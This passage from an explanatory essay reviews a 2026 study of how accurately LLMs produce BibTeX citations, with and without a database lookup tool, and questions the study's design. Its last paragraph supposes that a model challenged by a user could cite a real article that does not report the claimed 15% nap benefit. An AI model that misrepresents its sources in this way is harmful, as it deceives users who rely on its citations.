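*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a similar approach on 931 papers from four fields. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash first wrote references with web search, and 50.9% were correct in every detail. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most errors were omissions, and only 1.8% of all details were fabricated.

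Rao and Callison-Burch then tried two ways of adding a lookup tool that draws on several databases. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude called the tool themselves while searching. This corrected 43.4% of the wrong details but introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct ones. In the second, the model wrote each reference, a program looked up the paper, and the model revised the reference against the record. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct details became wrong.

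Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from revising works better. But the comparison gave the second method an advantage. Its program looked up each paper by the address or identifier in the test's records, whereas in the first method the model had to find these itself. A user who asks for a source can't supply the identifier of a paper that nobody has found yet. The team also built many of its correct answers with the same lookup tool, which may have inflated both methods' scores.

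Gaps in the databases limit how much the lookup tool helps. When the models called the tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, with higher rates for recent papers (14.7%) and papers on artificial intelligence (18.2%). When a lookup found nothing, the model kept the reference it had written from web search. A stricter system could withhold every reference without a record, which would block most fabricated references but also exclude real works missing from the databases.

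Neither database study included a user who doubted an answer. If the user in the nap example asked for proof, a model that could cite only database records could not cite the invented 2017 article, but it could still cite a real article on naps that does not report a 15% improvement.
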